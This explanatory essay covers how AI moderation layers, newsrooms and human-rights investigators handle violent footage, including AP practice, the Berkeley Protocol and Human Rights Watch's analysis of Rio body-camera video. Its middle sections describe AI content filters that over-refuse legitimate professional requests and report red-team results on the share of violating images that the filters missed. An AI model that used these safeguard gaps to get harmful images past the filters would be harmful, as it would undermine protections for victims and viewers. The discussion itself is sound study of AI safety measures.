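# Disturbing Footage and Multimodal AI: Professional Rules, Context-Sensitive Policies and Verified Access

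## What is disturbing footage, and what do AI systems do with it?

Disturbing footage means photographs, video or audio of real violence, injury, death or abuse that may distress viewers or harm the people shown. Journalists, archivists, pathologists and human-rights investigators handle it as part of their jobs, and their professions have developed rules about who may see it, in what form and why. They can now give some of that work to multimodal models, which are AI models that take in or produce images, video or audio as well as text. These models can describe a photograph, transcribe a recording or translate what a bystander shouts. The companies that run them screen for violent imagery, and their filters can block a pathologist who needs a wound described as well as a teenager making gore for fun.

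In an invented example, a 40-second phone video shows a market a few minutes after an air strike. Bodies lie between the stalls. Some of the dead and some of the people helping the injured are recognisable, and several of the helpers are talking close to the microphone.

A reporter with this file would want to know whether it shows what the sender claims. She might ask an AI system to translate the speech, read the shop signs, compare the skyline with photographs of the town, and find a few seconds that could be published without showing a recognisable dead person. An archivist needs a catalogue entry that lets a researcher find the video in twenty years and decide from the text alone whether to open it.

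The forensic pathologist would ask how many bodies are visible, what positions they are in, what injuries they show, and whether those injuries fit a blast or something else. A war-crimes investigator would ask for a time-stamped transcript, a search of each frame for munition fragments and uniforms, and a list of everyone identifiable by face or voice, so that their names stay out of any copy that leaves the office. All four already have the video, and none of them is asking an AI system to generate a new picture of a dead person.

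### The harms that rules try to prevent

Rules for footage like this are meant to prevent several harms, which fall on different people. The ethical guidelines of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, set out duties to the individuals filmed, the person who made the video and the audience. The harm to the audience is distress. WITNESS's *Ethical Wednesdays* notes that cumulative viewing can cause compassion fatigue, and that repeated viewing can cause vicarious trauma, which is psychological harm from repeated exposure to other people's suffering, including through recordings. An investigator who replays the market video fifty times is therefore at more risk than a stranger who scrolls past it once.

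The people in the video have other interests. The dead cannot consent, and their families may learn of a death from a stranger's post. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, favoured a warning screen for footage of the aftermath of an attack in Nigeria, partly to protect the privacy of victims whose faces were visible (*Video after Nigeria church attack*, 2023). A legal study, *Visual representation of armed conflict related deaths*, treats war images both as evidence in open-source investigations and as a possible means of degrading victims and communities. For the living, the danger can be physical. If a man in the market names the unit he believes ordered the strike, his voice may be enough for that unit to find him.

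Propaganda is a separate concern that depends heavily on who circulates the footage. WITNESS's *Images of Horror* (2014) observes that footage shot by groups like ISIS may one day serve as evidence in international trials, since perpetrators' own statements have often been the most incriminating. But circulating it can also give the perpetrators the publicity they need and violate the victims' dignity again.

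The last harm is false evidence. Somebody may have generated the market video with AI, replaced its sound, or recaptioned a real clip from another war. The recaptioned clip is the hardest for any filter to catch because the footage itself is unaltered.

A single "graphic violence" label cannot separate these harms, because it records only what a picture depicts. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers a free moderation model to developers, meaning businesses and organisations that build their own products on an AI company's model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines "violence" as "Content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury" and "violence/graphic" as the same content in graphic detail. The model accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. None of these categories concerns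 a witness's safety, the dignity of the dead, or whether a picture is authentic.

Frames from the market video would probably score high on both violence labels. They would score just as high if the pilot's own side had posted them in triumph, or if they came from another country's war. If the investigator blurred every face, the danger to witnesses would fall sharply, but the gore score would hardly change.

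The label can also miss disturbing images that contain little or no gore. Nieman Reports' *How Newsrooms Handle Graphic Images of Violence* recalls the photographs of Alan Kurdi, the small boy whose body washed ashore at Bodrum in Turkey, in which there was "no blood, no violence, no panic". A gore detector would have found little to flag in them, but newsrooms argued fiercely over whether to publish them.

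Finer lists of visible features help only somewhat. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy distinguishes, among other things, capital punishment, acts of brutality against restrained people, and knives or nails piercing skin. Moderators can apply such a list consistently, and it works reasonably well for the single purpose of warning viewers, since distress does depend on what is on the screen. The other harms call for a context-sensitive policy, a rule whose result depends on purpose, audience, setting or user as well as on what the image shows. The Anti-Defamation League's *Graphic violence policy enforcement and features checklist* points out that graphic footage can traumatise viewers and stoke identity-based violence, but that journalists and aid workers share it for legitimate reasons.

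### Analysis, generation and search

The user's request matters at least as much as what the picture shows. Analysis means describing, transcribing, classifying, translating or measuring footage that the user supplies. It creates no new violent images, and it can spare people from looking at existing ones. With a written description, for example, the archivist can catalogue the market video without playing it through. The harms analysis can add are mostly to privacy and accuracy. A model that names a bystander or works out which balcony the video was filmed from makes a witness easier to find, and a wrong translation can end up in a case file.

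Generation means producing new images, video or audio, or realistically altering existing footage. The main added risks are fabricated evidence, propaganda and new insults to real victims. For example, a user could add or remove bodies in the market footage, or put a known politician among the dead.

Analysis is harder to separate from generation in software than in written definitions. Blurring a face protects someone without deceiving anyone, but if a service does this with its image-editing tool, the request goes through the checks built for generation, and a bloody frame could fail them.

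Search finds footage that the user did not already have. A reporter may need this, for example to see the same strike from a second angle. But search also exposes the user to more violence than the one file they knew about, and it can send traffic to a perpetrator's channel or turn up copies that a family has spent months getting taken down. In 2014, WITNESS described something close to a commercial market for images of atrocities, and a buyer would use search to reach it.

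### The layers a request passes through

Suppose the reporter uploads a still from the market video and types her question. Up to four kinds of check may apply.

1. An input classifier examines the text and the image before the main model answers. A content classifier of this sort is a separate model that scores material against a policy and can block it.
2. The main model makes its own decision. Its training disposes it to answer, decline, or give a safer version of what the user asked for.
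3. An output monitor inspects the result before the user sees it.
4. Account-level enforcement looks across a user's requests over time. The company may warn, suspend or ban the user, and in some cases report them to the authorities.

Each layer can fail in two ways. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request the policy should allow, and under-blocking means allowing a request or output the policy should stop. Extra layers reduce under-blocking because a prohibited image has to get past all of them, but they tend to increase over-refusal because a legitimate request has to pass every one too.

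OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes this arrangement for image generation. Safety classifiers first assess each request and block those that break policy before they reach the image model. A multimodal "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks all text and images going into the image tool, and later the finished image. If it finds a violation at either point, the user gets no image. In the product's thinking mode, where the model reasons and uses tools before generating an image, the model also tries to turn harmful requests into harmless ones.

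OpenAI tested the system with prompts it wrote to provoke violations across all its safety categories, including violence. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which of the resulting images broke policy. OpenAI then measured how many of the violating images each layer would have caught.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
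| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those that the prompt checks caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that the image checks caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that at least one layer caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Bad images that both layers missed | 27 | 58 |

About 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes. Thinking mode drew far fewer bad images, which OpenAI credits to its training, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, perhaps because the images that get through the model's own rewriting are subtler and harder to spot.

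In the test behind the 99% figure, OpenAI counts an attempt as safe if the image was harmless or if a filter caught it. Every prompt was an attempt to break the rules, so the result measures how often the system prevents harmful images when users are trying to produce them. It doesn't measure how often the same filters would stop a medical illustrator or a news editor, and error rates on real violent images are a separate subject.

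OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results for violence and gore separately. Images 2.0 let an unsafe image through on 1.93% of the hostile prompts in that category, compared with 0.64% for one of the two newer models and 1.93% for the other. None of those differences was statistically significant.

The same card describes a design change that may matter more for professionals. OpenAI added a joint analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt to catch malicious edits. A frame of the market and the words "add my neighbour here" may each look acceptable alone. Analysing them together moves the system modestly from labelling pictures towards judging requests. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports usage of 4 billion images a week, so even rare errors, whether wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing an image, would affect many people.

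These documents describe the fourth layer in less detail. Both image cards describe account suspensions only for patterns of biological misuse, such as attempts to get diagrams for making toxins. Elsewhere, OpenAI advises developers to attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each end user. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, is to reduce the chance that one person's misuse disrupts access for a whole organisation. If two hundred reporters in a newsroom share one account without these identifiers, one reporter's misuse is more likely to disrupt access for the rest.

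Analyzing an image may involve different safety layers from generating one. When the pathologist uploads a frame and asks for a description of the injuries, the output is text, so there is no finished picture to inspect. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that its classifiers assess text, image and audio content in real time, alongside human review. The company's card for two of its recent chat models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on vision, and image generation is covered in separate cards. What OpenAI's written rules permit on gore is a separate question from which filter enforces them.

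A block in the image editor is therefore poor evidence that the chat model would refuse to describe the same frame. When someone runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own computer, the only restrictions come from the model's training unless the user installs filters.

### Hard limits

A user's purpose can reasonably change how an AI system responds to most violent footage. The main exception is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI companies treat it as a hard limit, which means they prohibit it within the service whatever the user's status or purpose. The limit concerns sexual abuse, so showing a wounded or dead child does not bring the market video under it.

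The law is much of the reason the rules on CSAM are so firm. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing CSAM images is a crime in most of the world, and that the children in them are revictimised each time someone looks. Requests to analyse CSAM are therefore treated no more leniently than other requests involving it, even though the user already has the file. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for detailed descriptions of it.

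Two tools detect such uploads. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, estimates whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM. OpenAI says it bans anyone who uploads or tries to generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In November 2026 the company added a graduated response to attempts to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT will show a warning, remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or reports to the authorities.

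Detection doesn't catch everything the rule prohibits. OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier that same month. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that its main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with roughly 85 to 90% for the other racial groups reported.

Journalists, hospital staff and AI company employees are rarely exempt from restrictions on CSAM. OpenAI says that US law forbids even its own safety testers to test models with CSAM, including simulated material.

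The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a new offence of possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to make CSAM, with narrow exceptions. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have defences, and ministers gain a power to permit relevant organisations to possess such models for purposes like testing. When the government announced its testing plan, it expected technology firms and child-safety charities to act as "authorised testers", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Because the permission comes from the state and goes to designated bodies, an AI company could not create it by checking a customer's credentials.

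A company can offer vetted organisations help with detection. OpenAI gives its classifier free to organisations it approves. ROOST, a group that builds open-source safety tools, reports in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that approval requires a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. An approved organisation can use the classifier to check images uploaded to its own service, but approval does not entitle anyone there to ask ChatGPT to describe those images.

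## How do newsrooms decide what to circulate and what to publish?

A newsroom that receives a violent clip has to decide whether it is real, who on the staff should watch it, whether to pass it to other journalists and what to show the public. An editor may watch all of a video that readers see only as one cropped still.

Newsrooms have no common rulebook for these decisions, at least in the United States. Kelly McBride of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, says in Poynter (2023) that "every news organization has to make these decisions for itself". But editors at different kinds of outlets describe a similar sequence of steps.

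### From arrival to a senior editor

Newsrooms first verify the footage. On the day Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's deposed ruler, died in October 2011, the Associated Press (AP), an agency that supplies text, pictures and video to other outlets, had sent out two stills by noon. One was a frame from Al Jazeera. The other came from a video that a rebel fighter had shot and the broadcaster Al Arabiya had passed on. AP's spokesman told Poynter (2011) that staff watched the underlying video before they felt comfortable releasing a photo from it. In Sirte, a photographer for the French agency AFP noticed fighters gathered round a phone, whose owner had filmed the capture minutes earlier, and took a picture of the screen.

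Newsrooms also try to work out who made a clip, because that affects whether they use it at all. During the fighting around Kobani in northern Syria, the Associated Press (AP) distributed a video that militants had posted online. In an AP account, Fergus Bell of the agency explained that the camera was so close to Islamic State forces that a militant must have been holding it. AP labelled the source, and journalists who knew the region helped confirm that the footage was authentic.

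Few people need to see the raw file. Some outlets limit how many staff view gory material, or rotate the staff who view it, to reduce the risk of vicarious trauma, according to the Online News Association's *Sensational and Gory Material*.

Hard cases go to senior staff. The decisions that reach a standards editor are those on which thoughtful, experienced journalists can disagree, according to *A standards editor's job begins where the rulebook ends*, in the trade magazine Editor and Publisher. In the Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, a study of how newsrooms use material filmed by the public, CNN's Deborah Rayner said that a picture may wait quite some time while senior staff argue about whether and how to use it. In 2019, USA Today's leadership held a video call about a photograph of a father and daughter who had drowned at the US-Mexico border. They agreed unanimously to publish it but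 limit its use.

The BBC relies less on producers to recognise hard cases. Its Editorial Guidelines include mandatory referrals, decisions that a programme team must take to a more senior editor or to editorial policy staff. Ofcom, which regulates the BBC, also enforces a context-sensitive policy. *Section two* of its code, on harm and offence, requires context to justify any material that may offend, including violence, distress and violations of human dignity. Ofcom has proposed equivalent rules for the BBC's online material that adapt the meaning of "context" to how people use the web.

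### The tests editors apply

Editors mainly weigh news value against harm. Barbie Zelizer, a scholar of news images, writes in Nieman Reports that if editors cannot tell the story without the picture, they must publish it, however distressing it is. Under AP's looser guidance, editors discuss a highly graphic image and decide whether the news value justifies showing it.

A picture that passes this test may still contain more than the story needs. Bell said that AP never uses more than it "absolutely" has to. The Irish Times' *Shocking images* applied the same idea to pictures of Gaddafi's death. Many people doubted he was dead until they saw the pictures, so the paper ran one. It rejected more brutal shots because they added nothing readers needed to know about how he died.

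Newsrooms consider relatives and the dignity of the dead separately from the audience's distress. Bell mentions the implications for relatives, and AP's standards editor, John Daniszewski, told Poynter that the agency holds back many pictures of mangled bodies partly out of respect for victims and their families. On these grounds, an editor might reject a fairly bloodless close-up of an identifiable dead child but accept a bloodier scene shot from across the street.

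Editors also consider whether publication would serve the perpetrator. AP avoids showing hostages and prisoners in ways that would benefit their captors, though it occasionally makes an exception to establish proof of life. New Zealand's broadcasting regulator, the BSA, has a more detailed checklist for attackers' own footage. Its *Guidance Note on Reporting on Terrorism* directs broadcasters to look for cues meant for other extremists, instructional content, and clips filmed from the attacker's point of view. A gunman filmed such a clip when he killed two television journalists in Virginia in 2015. The Sun, a British tabloid, published a frame from it that showed the muzzle flash. Susie Linfield, who studies photographs of political violence, argued that newspapers should not have published such images.

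### Frame, warning and review

Once an image passes those tests, editors still have to decide what the audience will see. They can crop out the worst part of a picture, choose a shot from further away, or run it in black and white. CBS News may blur the faces of dead people who are clearly visible. *Ethical Principles in the Portrayal of Death and Suffering* (Raippalinna, Mononen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 Finnish photographers interviewed about covering the war in Ukraine often represented death through details such as bloody shoes or a watch. One of them thought that showing the painted nails of a dead woman in Bucha, where Russian forces had killed civilians, was a proper way to do this.

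Warnings work best when they leave the viewer a choice. After the 2013 chemical attack in Syria, Channel 4 News in Britain built click-through barriers so that children would be less likely to come across the footage by accident. The editor of i, a British daily, kept the worst Gaddafi pictures off the front page, where readers would have had no choice about seeing them, and used a column carried by The Independent to warn of others inside.

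A warning on a website does little for people who see the picture elsewhere without it. The Guardian's readers' editor, Paul Chadwick, supported the paper's decision to publish the 2019 drowning photograph but accepted readers' complaints about how it had done so. iMediaEthics' *Guardian readers complain about graphic migrants photo use* recounts that the image had also appeared on social media and in apps without context or warning. Nicole Dahmen, a journalism professor, would put a graphic image on a single page with a clearly labelled link and keep it off the outlet's social media accounts. That seems sensible, though people could still take screenshots.

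CBS also limits the repetition of graphic footage. It avoids using such footage as "wallpaper" behind a presenter and tends to keep the most graphic images out of headlines and promotional clips. A filter that scored each frame separately would miss these limits, because they depend on how footage is used rather than what it shows.

Review continues after publication, through complaints, readers' editors and, for broadcasters in some countries, a regulator. About 800 people complained to the BBC, ITV and Ofcom after British bulletins showed footage a passer-by had filmed in the aftermath of the soldier Lee Rigby's murder in 2013. Trusting News' *Heartbreaking Minneapolis shooting is a reminder for journalists* urges outlets to explain publicly why they showed such footage or withheld it, even if only in a sentence linking to a column about the decision.

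### AP's two standards

Most newsrooms have one public audience. AP also has other newsrooms as customers, and it uses a different standard for each route.

AP is "somewhat less restrictive" with material it sends to other newsrooms, Daniszewski told Poynter, because it believes they can make their own decisions about standards. It flags graphic footage so that their editors know to evaluate it. AP often leaves graphic imagery out of customer-ready material, which it prepares for the public to see. If it judges an image very important, it prepares a warning that appears before anyone can open the image online.

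The arrangement suits an agency whose customers have different standards. Reuters editors told the Tow Center that groups of broadcasters differ in what they can run, and that some happily show pictures that would shock a British audience. If an agency applied the strictest customer's standard to everyone, it would withhold pictures that others had good reason to use, while applying the loosest standard directly to the public would show those pictures to people who had never asked for them.

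Access through newsrooms is also limited, even for professional subscribers. AP distributed photographs and video of Gaddafi's corpse but held back some images because they were particularly bloody and most subscribers were unlikely to use them, according to *Across Atlantic, disquiet over Gadhafi coverage*. Senior editors discussed each image individually.

AP can reasonably send out footage that it would not show the public, for three reasons. It knows who the recipients are. It supplies them under contract, so it can set conditions and hold them to those conditions. And an editor at the receiving outlet, who is responsible for what that outlet publishes, reviews the footage before the public sees it. This review probably matters most, because the editor can stop a picture from running, whereas AP can penalize misuse under the contract only after it has happened.

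The Gaddafi front pages suggest that these second editors do use their judgement. AP, Reuters and AFP had all transmitted graphic stills, yet of the 424 American front pages that Poynter (2011) examined, only seven carried large pictures of Gaddafi dead. Another five used a large photograph of him bloodied but alive, and at least a dozen ran small versions of either. Most showed celebrating Libyans or archive portraits.

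The two routes are not completely separate. AP also put phone video of Gaddafi on its public YouTube channel, where the only safeguard was a warning. Once one subscriber publishes a clip, anyone can copy it.

Like AP, an AI company serving ordinary consumers has a contract of sorts with its users, who accept its terms of service. But the company often doesn't know what a user does for a living, and there may be no second editor to review its answer before the user acts on it.

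### Four cases that divided journalists

The case for showing Gaddafi's body was that the images helped resolve conflicting reports. Mary Hockaday, the BBC's newsroom head, wrote that they were an important part of confirming his death. Al Tompkins, who taught at Poynter, wanted a much stronger justification: "Just to use the images because you can is not a good enough answer." He accepted that gruesome photographs could be justified if they were relevant to a question of public interest, such as how Gaddafi died.

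Broadcasters handled the Gadhafi footage differently. The German channel ZDF showed a few images and told viewers it was withholding others for the sake of human dignity, while the main stations in Spain and Belgium gave no warning, according to International Business Times' *Shock image threshold falls under internet pressure*. In Britain, 473 people complained about the BBC's coverage, 58 about Sky News and 29 about Channel 4 News. Ofcom declined to pursue the complaints, judging the footage "appropriately limited" both before and after the evening hour when adult material may begin, as iMediaEthics' *Footage of Gadhafi Before Death OK to Air, UK regulator says* reports. Other viewers objected to repeated replays of the death. They had a point, since the need to prove he was dead justifies showing the body but does little to justify replaying the footage many times.

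In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Photographs were not needed to prove that the killings had happened, but some prominent journalists, including CNN's Jake Tapper, wondered whether pictures of the wounds might shock politicians into acting on guns. John Temple, who had published a photograph of a dead student after the 1999 Columbine shooting, feared that such pictures would inspire other killers and that people would use them to torment families.

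The Journalist's Resource article *Should news outlets show graphic images of mass shooting victims?* put that question to a dozen experts. Most thought journalists should try their best to get consent from victims or surviving relatives. Jennifer Midberry, a former photojournalist, said reporters should tell families that the pictures will turn up on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that people will turn them into hurtful memes. Zelizer disagreed with this approach. She argued that any event newsworthy enough to describe in words is newsworthy enough to show, and that nobody can know the consequences in advance.

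The evidence that shocking pictures change policy is thin. Samuel Robert Lichter, a communication professor, pointed to research showing that people find ways to avoid evidence that contradicts their beliefs. In a 2021 study by Dahmen and colleagues, visual journalists said that graphic images were not inherently more powerful than less graphic ones. One study of European newspapers found that positive humanitarian stories about migrants increased after the photographs of Alan Kurdi appeared, then fell back within about a week. A second study found a longer effect on social media, where most users switched from "migrant" to "refugee" for at least two months. Neither study shows that a photograph changed a law. The case for publishing a picture as a historical record is stronger because it doesn't depend on how people react. The New York Times used that reasoning when it published Lynsey Addario's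 photographs of dead civilians in Ukraine, which could be evidence of war crimes.

During the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023, the most difficult footage often came from perpetrators. The New York Times reported that Hamas was posting videos to spread terror. AP's rule on hostages was meant for this situation, and CBS had its rule against repetition, but some news coverage still ran hostage footage in a loop. Broadcasters with sound policies can fail to follow them during hours of rolling coverage.

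In September 2025 a gunman shot the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in front of hundreds of people at a Utah college. Television networks showed Kirk tossing a hat to the crowd moments before and people scattering afterwards. *Graphic video of Kirk shooting was everywhere online* (Bauder, 2025) reports that millions of people watched the shooting itself on social media, sometimes in slow motion. TMZ and the New York Post ran versions with Kirk's image blurred. Poynter's *The haunting reach of political violence online* reports that its writer knew of no major outlet that had shown the unedited close-up of the wound.

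Bauder asks whether the networks' restraint made any practical difference. It didn't keep the footage from the public, but it made people watching the news less likely to come across the killing by accident. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues that careful outlets also help to signal that such violence deserves stigma. Newsrooms could withhold the moment of impact without weakening the story much, because everyone agreed that Kirk had been shot.

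After federal officers killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, use-of-force experts said that bystander footage contradicted the Trump administration's account, according to *Videos of deadly Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti contradict Trump administration statements* (Mustian and Biesecker, 2026). An edit that stopped before the shooting could remove the seconds in dispute.

### Are distant victims shown more graphically?

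Critics say Western newsrooms protect their own dead more than foreigners when they apply these tests. The media ethics group iMediaEthics examined coverage of the 2007 assassination of the Pakistani politician Benazir Bhutto. Many American outlets printed photographs of a weeping man surrounded by dismembered bodies. He was at the scene for more than an hour, but the group found that none of the Western journalists there had learned his name. Rhonda Shearer, who runs iMediaEthics, told Nieman Reports that this "would just never happen" with an American scene.

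A photographer replied by citing the pictures of the September 11 attacks. Shearer answered that very few of them showed dead Americans, and that the most graphic one in the mainstream press showed a severed hand. The contrast is revealing, but it involves only two events.

Raippalinna and colleagues found a similar concern about coverage of the war in Ukraine. Finnish photographers said that their country's media mostly showed dead Russian soldiers and seldom dead Ukrainians. This was partly because Ukraine did not allow journalists to photograph its own dead or suffering soldiers. Several interviewees also thought that Finnish media had openly taken Ukraine's side. The study reports the photographers' impressions and did not count published pictures, so the size of the gap is unknown.

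Al-Amyn Sumar, a lawyer for The New York Times, said the paper tries very hard to be consistent and has published photographs of victims of all races. Access explains some of the difference in which victims newsrooms show, at home as well as abroad, because American police usually tape off a shooting before photographers can get near the bodies. The Online News Association describes another defence, that a local paper may act as a member of its community and spare neighbours a picture of a child they knew, but adds that a newsroom that wants to care equally about everyone should use one standard everywhere.

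Some journalists who work abroad argue that withholding images can also wrong the victims. Liz Sly, then The Washington Post's Beirut bureau chief, suggested that leaving Syrian children to die "in silence in the dark" might violate their dignity more than publishing would. In one shelled Ukrainian village, a resident took a photographer to a body in the rubble because people there wanted the world to know. This is a good argument for showing foreign victims, but it doesn't explain why the same newsroom would show fewer victims at home.

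Editors can check for bias by considering whether their judgement would be the same whoever the victims were and wherever the event happened, according to guidance quoted in iMediaEthics' *NYT, AP, USA Today on Why they published Dead Migrants Photo*. The check is easy, but a biased editor could do it and still see no problem with their decision.

### What would happen to the market video?

If the market video reached AP, staff would first try to find out who filmed it, where and when. If the pilot's side had posted it, AP would label the source and consider whether distributing the video gave that side a platform.

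A small group of editors would then discuss the footage's news value. The case for showing bodies would be stronger if the government denied that any civilians had died. If nobody disputed the deaths, a wide shot of the wrecked stalls might be enough.

AP could plausibly send newsrooms a fairly full version flagged as graphic, perhaps without the closest shots of the dead. Its customer-ready version would be milder, for example one distant frame behind a warning. A broadcaster that took the fuller version might blur the faces of the dead, play the clip once and keep it out of the headlines. An editor in Europe or America could ask whether they would run the same cut if the market were in their own city.

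The people helping the injured need different protection. Finnish photographers in Ukraine sometimes made people unrecognisable, or removed buildings and landforms that revealed a location. The voice of the man who names the military unit would need to be altered or cut before the file went to any subscriber, because the next editor wouldn't know from a "graphic" flag that the sound was a problem.

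## How do human-rights investigators handle violent footage?

Editors crop, blur and shorten footage to protect people. A human-rights investigator who did that to the only copy could destroy evidence. In the market video, blurring a dead man's chest would hide the wound that suggests what killed him. Cropping the edge of a frame could remove a munition fragment, or a shadow that helps an analyst work out the time of day. Cutting the voice of the man who names the military unit would protect him but also remove the best lead on who ordered the strike.

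Investigators often can't tell at the start which parts of the footage they will need. A case about who fired may become one about whether a second strike hit the people helping the injured. A few seemingly unimportant seconds of someone looking up at the sky would then matter a great deal.

Investigators lose more when footage is deleted than when it is edited. Graphic material "could have high probative value" but is among the content most likely to disappear from the internet, according to the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Footage that stays online may still lose information, because platforms often convert uploads to another format and strip out metadata, the embedded details such as when and where a phone recorded the file.

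Investigators therefore keep the original whole and restrict who can open it. They do any blurring and cutting on copies.

### The Berkeley Protocol, step by step

The Berkeley Protocol, which OHCHR published in its final edition in 2022, sets standards for investigations that use publicly available online material. Its guidance is not legally binding and is based on more than 150 consultations with experts rather than on trials comparing methods. Videos that witnesses send privately fall outside its strict scope, but its rules for storing and checking files apply just as well to them.

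Before downloading any footage, investigators list who might want to attack the investigation, usually the alleged perpetrators (including governments) and their supporters, and assess what those people could do. They also study who in the area owns a phone and posts video. Women who share a phone with male relatives may avoid discussing sexual violence on it, and abuse inside a home leaves less footage than an eviction in the street. A large collection of videos can therefore give an unbalanced picture of which crimes took place. At this stage the organisation also sets its rules on keeping, deleting, opening and sharing files.

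Next, investigators decide whether to collect an item. They should collect it only if they can explain why it may be relevant, partly because collecting too much intrudes on people's privacy. This rule doesn't justify trimming a video after they collect it. If a platform seems likely to remove the item, they save the most reliable version they have and look for a better one later.

Investigators collecting footage as evidence for court need to save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. It is good practice to also save the video file itself, its metadata, any comments that help explain it, and a record of who collected it, when and from which IP address.

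The investigator or the collection tool then computes a hash, a string of characters that works as the file's fingerprint. Software calculates it from all the data in the file, so an exact copy has the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a different one. If the hashes still match three years later, the file has not changed since it was collected. A match does not show whether the video was faked or altered before then.

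Investigators preserve that first file, the "evidentiary copy", exactly as it arrived. Analysts use separate working copies, ideally on a separate storage system, and log every change, including each copy made. Because disks decay, OHCHR relays technicians' advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Staff should also regularly recheck the hashes of random samples.

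The handling log, or chain of custody, records who has held the item, when they held it and what they did with it. Suppose the market video passes from a shopkeeper to a local activist and then to an investigator, who gives a copy to an audio laboratory. Each handover needs a name, a date and a time. The other side's lawyers could use a gap in the record to challenge the video, even though the gap wouldn't prove that someone had altered the file.

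In the United States, state and federal courts lack clear and consistent guidelines on how to store, present and use video, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's Visual Evidence Lab. The lab brought together lawyers, journalists, forensic specialists and human-rights workers to discuss the problem in April 2025. An investigator who doesn't know which country or court will hear a case is safer keeping more records than any one court is likely to want.

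### Verification, access and the people shown

To verify a video, investigators examine its source, the file itself and what the footage shows, then check whether the findings are consistent. They try to trace the video to its earliest appearance. OHCHR advises them to write "first copy found online" instead of "first copy online", because an earlier one may have disappeared or circulated only in private messages. They also look through the uploader's history. If an account posts about a war, for instance, they check whether its other posts suggest that the owner is in the country where the war is being fought.

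Investigators check the metadata and look for signs of editing. Not knowing who made the footage weakens it as evidence but seldom rules it out, since other checks can authenticate it. The protocol is stricter about identifying people, and requires a forensic expert for any identification by face or gait, with or without software. If a multimodal model matched a soldier in the footage to a particular man, the match would therefore be a lead at most.

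Access rules specify who inside the organisation can open which files, and the database settings should enforce them. Outside partners sign agreements to follow the same rules. Investigators also browse under false online identities, so that a perpetrator who traces the visit learns nothing about them or the people helping them. When they write up the case, they separate confidential sources and methods from the material they must disclose in court. People under suspicion also need protection, because a mistaken accusation can harm them for years.

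Using a multimodal model adds another tool to this process and, often, another company. OHCHR asks investigators who use automated monitoring tools to record the tool's name, its version and what they entered. The same practice would suit AI analysis, with investigators logging the model, the prompt and the working copy, because a later model may translate the same sentence differently.

Another company's involvement is harder to deal with. OHCHR warns that relying on a third party can be a problem for confidential investigations, and that companies may yield to government pressure for private information. If the government under investigation has influence over the company, uploading a witness's voice could be dangerous. An organisation that builds its own tools keeps control of its data, but few have the time, money and expertise to do so. Providers of free tools may sell user data, and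 the opposing side can challenge the use of an obscure free tool at trial.

### Human Rights Watch and the Rio police cameras

On 28 October 2025, about 2,500 police officers raided two low-income areas of Rio de Janeiro to arrest alleged members of the drug gang Comando Vermelho. The raid killed five officers, one of whom died of his injuries weeks later, and 117 other people. Police also killed two men who fled before the raid began. It was Brazil's deadliest documented one-day police operation, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Strategy of Death* (2026). A Supreme Court order requires Rio's police to wear body cameras, but only 23% of the officers wore them that day.

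Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) explains how the organisation examined the recordings. Between March and June 2026, Brazilian officials gave the organisation nearly 2 terabytes of data, including 8,800 pages of investigative records, autopsies of 122 people and body-camera footage from nearly 500 officers. Rio's Public Defender's Office, which supplied the footage and autopsies, worked on the investigation with Human Rights Watch and a university research project.

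Human Rights Watch's written account gives 4,400 hours of footage, but the narrator of the accompanying video says nearly 4,000. The gap doesn't seem to be between footage received and footage reviewed, because *A Strategy of Death* gives the larger figure for what researchers analysed and the video gives the smaller one for what they received. The Portuguese version of the account, *Inteligência artificial a serviço dos direitos humanos* (2026), still had both figures after an edit on 3 November. The larger figure is probably right, because it appears in both written reports and equals 183 days, which fits the organisation's estimate that watching everything without a break would take half a year.

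A small team could not have watched all of it in time, so the researchers used AI to decide where to look. They combined trained models with their own software to synchronise the recordings, map where each officer was, and scan for gunshots and signs of tampering. This gave them a searchable platform where they could follow the raid as one event rather than as thousands of separate files.

One model searched for moments when a camera kept recording but something covered its lens. In an alley, for example, an officer's camera filmed a large group of colleagues walking past before he covered the lens. He or another officer then warned that the team had a camera.

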